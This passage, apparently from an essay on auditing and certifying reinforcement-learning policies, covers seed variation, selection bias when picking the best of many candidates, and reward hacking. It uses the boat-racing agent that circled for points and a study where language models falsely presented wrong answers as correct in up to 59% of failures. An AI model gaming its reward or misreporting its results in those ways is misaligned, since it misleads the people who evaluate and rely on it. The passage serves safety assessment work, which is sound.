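Developers who measure variation between runs usually compare scores, which can miss differences that matter for safety. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on an arithmetic puzzle that involves combining four numbers to reach a target. Before this training, the model often admitted when an attempt had failed, but the reward depended only on solving the puzzle.

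In 20 training runs by Feng and colleagues, the models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The researchers then kept the seed and the data order fixed and changed only how the computer divided each batch of work, which makes no mathematical difference but changes the rounding. Across six of these configurations, the admission rate still ranged from 19% to 85%. Repeating a configuration exactly gave the same result all five times.

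The share of puzzles solved also varied more with larger models, so the contrast was less clear. Still, an applicant who shows that ten seeds give similar collision rates has not shown that the ten policies are similar in other ways.

### Auditing the choice of policy

The record should include rejected candidates because choosing the best candidate inflates its test score, as with the ten candidate models under AMLAS-RL. The effect can be large when tests are short. Suppose a team trains 20 delivery-vehicle policies that all crash in 12% of missions, above the vehicle's limit of 10%, and tests each one on 200 missions. A single policy has about a 23% chance of crashing in 10% or fewer of its test missions by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is over 99%. The best of them will typically crash in about 8% of its test missions and so appear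 to pass comfortably.

If every candidate drives the same 200 layouts, their results will be more alike and the effect will be somewhat weaker. Longer tests also weaken it, and with 2,000 missions per candidate, the chance that at least one of the 20 candidates passes falls to about 5%.

An assessor who knows there were 20 candidates can demand a stronger result or a fresh test. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that researchers who select seeds may unknowingly make many comparisons and report the luckiest result. Some did this deliberately, and *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) notes that several well-known codebases included a search for the best random seed.

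Choosing the best candidate is reasonable in itself, since the product will contain only one policy and Tanaka and Mahmood's results suggest that some seeds produce better policies than others. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports tests of a real robot arm that learned by imitation rather than reinforcement. A policy from one seed succeeded in six of ten attempts, while a policy from another failed all ten and then failed ten more in a repeat test.

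Supporters of certifying the finished policy can therefore argue, correctly, that the rejected candidates are irrelevant to the failure rate measured in a fresh, independent test of the selected policy. But the rejected candidates still help an assessor judge what will happen after retraining, which requires a new certificate under the Delft rules. If only one seed in 20 gave a safe policy, the operator should expect to need several attempts to get another.

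### A fully traced reward can still go wrong

The reward function looks like the best place to find an explanation, because the agent learned to maximise it. *Reward hacking* is the main reason this can fail. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define it as what happens when optimising an imperfect reward leads to poor performance on the true reward, meaning what the designers actually want. They call a pair of reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

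$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ is the expected return under the training reward and $J_2$ under the true one. Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then improves the score while making the behaviour worse.

The delivery vehicle's penalty for unsafe zones is hackable in this sense. Suppose one policy spends 19 steps in the zones on every mission, and another spends 60 steps there on one mission in ten and none on the rest. At 0.1 per step, the first policy's average penalty is 1.9 and the second's is 0.6. Training therefore favours the second policy, even though it breaks the 20-step limit on a tenth of its missions and the first policy never breaks it.

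Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all stochastic policies, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This result is of limited practical concern because two bad policies that training would never reach are enough to make a pair hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical definition, under which reward hacking occurs only if the optimised policy earns less true reward than an existing baseline, such as typical human driving.

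In a well-known case that Skalse and colleagues cite, an agent in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the course. The reward was just points in a game, so the developers could have documented it completely. An auditor could have traced each point to a line of code, replayed the run and seen the same behavior.

The record would have been useful after someone saw the boat circling, because the bonus points explain why it did so. Predicting the behaviour would have been harder, because the reviewer would have had to notice that circling was possible, that it scored higher than racing and that the agent was likely to discover it.

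Skalse and colleagues also describe cases in which true performance rose with the training reward at first, then suddenly collapsed while the reward kept climbing. A record of the reward alone would have shown steady progress. The York team was therefore right to log collisions and zone time separately, and the decision about when to stop training matters for the same reason.

It is hard to say how common reward hacking is. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which it appeared in five of nine settings, but the researchers had built the imperfect rewards by hand to look for it, so the result doesn't show how often it occurs in ordinary projects. Feng and colleagues give more recent figures for a related problem. In their 20 runs with a small model, the model falsely presented a wrong answer as correct in 9% to 28% of its failures. In 19 runs with a larger model, the range was 2%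 to 59%. These false claims earned no reward, so they are not strictly reward hacking, but they are unwanted behaviour that the reward did not prevent.

### How much of the behaviour the record accounts for

Feng and colleagues' study also comes close to testing whether someone could predict behaviour from the training set-up. Their algorithm compares several answers to the same puzzle and makes the words of failed answers less likely, so it also penalises an honest admission at the end of a failed answer. A careful reader of the training code could have predicted that admissions would become rarer. Admissions did fall slightly on average, from 68% to 63%, but they rose in ten of the 20 runs, so the prediction would have been wrong for half of the models.

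*Why2Speak* (2026) reports a similar problem with reward functions. It compares two, with three seeds for each, on a measure of "behavioural dependence". With one reward the results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so even the sign depended on the seed. The variation between runs was larger than the difference between the rewards. Three seeds are too few for a precise comparison, but they show that an assessor could not have inferred the result from the reward function.

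Training may not optimise exactly the formula that developers wrote down. When they train language models, one program often generates the answers and another calculates the updates. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) points out that if the two programs assign different probabilities to the same word, training optimises a different objective from the written one. Changes to the formula can also affect learning even when they leave the best policy the same. For example, Henderson and colleagues found that one algorithm failed to learn when they multiplied every reward by the same very small positive number.

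Training records are more informative about behaviour that training specifies clearly. Feng and colleagues taught their model to open some answers with "Thanks for the question." but gave it no rule for when. After reinforcement learning, the phrase's frequency ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. When they then tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end.

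This suggests that an assessor can use the record to decide where to test. The assessor can compare the safety requirements with the reward, the constraints and the training examples, and mark every requirement that none of them enforces. The record won't show how the policy behaves in those cases. For the delivery vehicle, the 20-step limit would be one of the first things to test.

### Other ways to get an explanation

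Developers can use measurements that are not in the reward to catch reward hacking without having to explain it. A count of finished races would have exposed the boat's behaviour immediately. But developers who use such a measurement to choose among 20 candidates are optimising for it too, so the assessor should withhold some measurements from them. The measurements also need checking. In Feng and colleagues' tests of a much larger model, an automatic detector measured admission rates of 6% to 63% across eight runs, while readers who judged the answers blind found rates of 17% to 100%.

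**Interpretable policies** let assessors examine the behaviour directly. Engineers can run the network in many situations, record its actions and fit a *decision tree* (a set of nested if-then rules) to imitate it. One branch might stop both wheels when an obstacle is closer than 0.3 metres, and an assessor could trace that rule to a requirement, as in conventional software. Some of the situations should come from runs in which the tree controls the robot, because a small mistake by the tree can take the robot to places the network never visited.

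The benefit is greatest if the tree replaces the network in the product. If the developers ship the network and submit the tree only as an explanation, the two will sometimes choose different actions. Suppose they agree on 99% of steps, and whether they agree on one step is independent of the others. The delivery vehicle's successful missions took about 89 steps, so about 59% of them would include at least one disagreement, and the tree wouldn't show where it occurred.

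A tree that replaces the network may perform worse and can still be hard to read, since ten levels of questions can produce 1,024 final branches. Delseny and colleagues also list instability as a weakness of decision trees. If a slightly different sample of situations produces a different tree, an assessor should be wary of treating either tree as *the* explanation. Trees are most promising for small tasks with a few meaningful inputs, where an engineer can review every branch.

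The remaining option is to give up on explaining the weights and test the policy throughout its **operational design domain**, the declared conditions for its use. The applicant then links each requirement to test results instead of lines of code. This is reasonable for requirements that the tests measure. But the boat never left the racecourse, so testing it in all weathers and from every starting position would not have helped unless someone also checked that it finished the race.

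The FAA's Overarching Properties, which Tambon and colleagues describe as a possible alternative to DO-178C for learned components, address this gap more directly. The applicant must show that the specified behaviour is what people want, that the product behaves as specified in foreseeable conditions, and that anything in it beyond the specification has no unacceptable effect on safety. The last condition would cover habits a policy learns that nobody specified. Tambon and colleagues noted in 2021 that there was no clear checklist for meeting these conditions, which makes them hard to enforce.

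### A test of the record's value

An experiment could measure whether training records help assessors predict failures. Researchers would train a few dozen policies with different rewards, simulators and seeds, then find out how each one fails in conditions that the assessors never see. One group of assessors would get the policies and ordinary test results. A second group would get the same material plus the training record. Both groups would estimate the probability of each possible failure, and the researchers would compare the estimates with what happened.

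Another group should receive a record from the wrong policy, to check whether extra documentation only makes assessors more confident. All groups should have the same amount of time, because time spent reading logs could be spent running more tests. If the record raised the share of correct yes-or-no predictions from 65% to 75%, the researchers would need about 330 independent predictions per group to have a good chance of detecting the improvement.

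Nobody appears to have published such a study. Its results would probably depend on the kind of failure. In one of Feng and colleagues' experiments, ten runs continued from the same saved state halfway through training, with the same settings and data order but different random choices. Their final admission rates ranged from 11% to 88%, the widest spread in eight such experiments. An assessor could not have told the ten models apart by reading the training plan, but could have done so with a short test of each. A training record should be more useful for failures that the tests missed, like those on the wet warehouse floor, where friction was outside the simulator's range.
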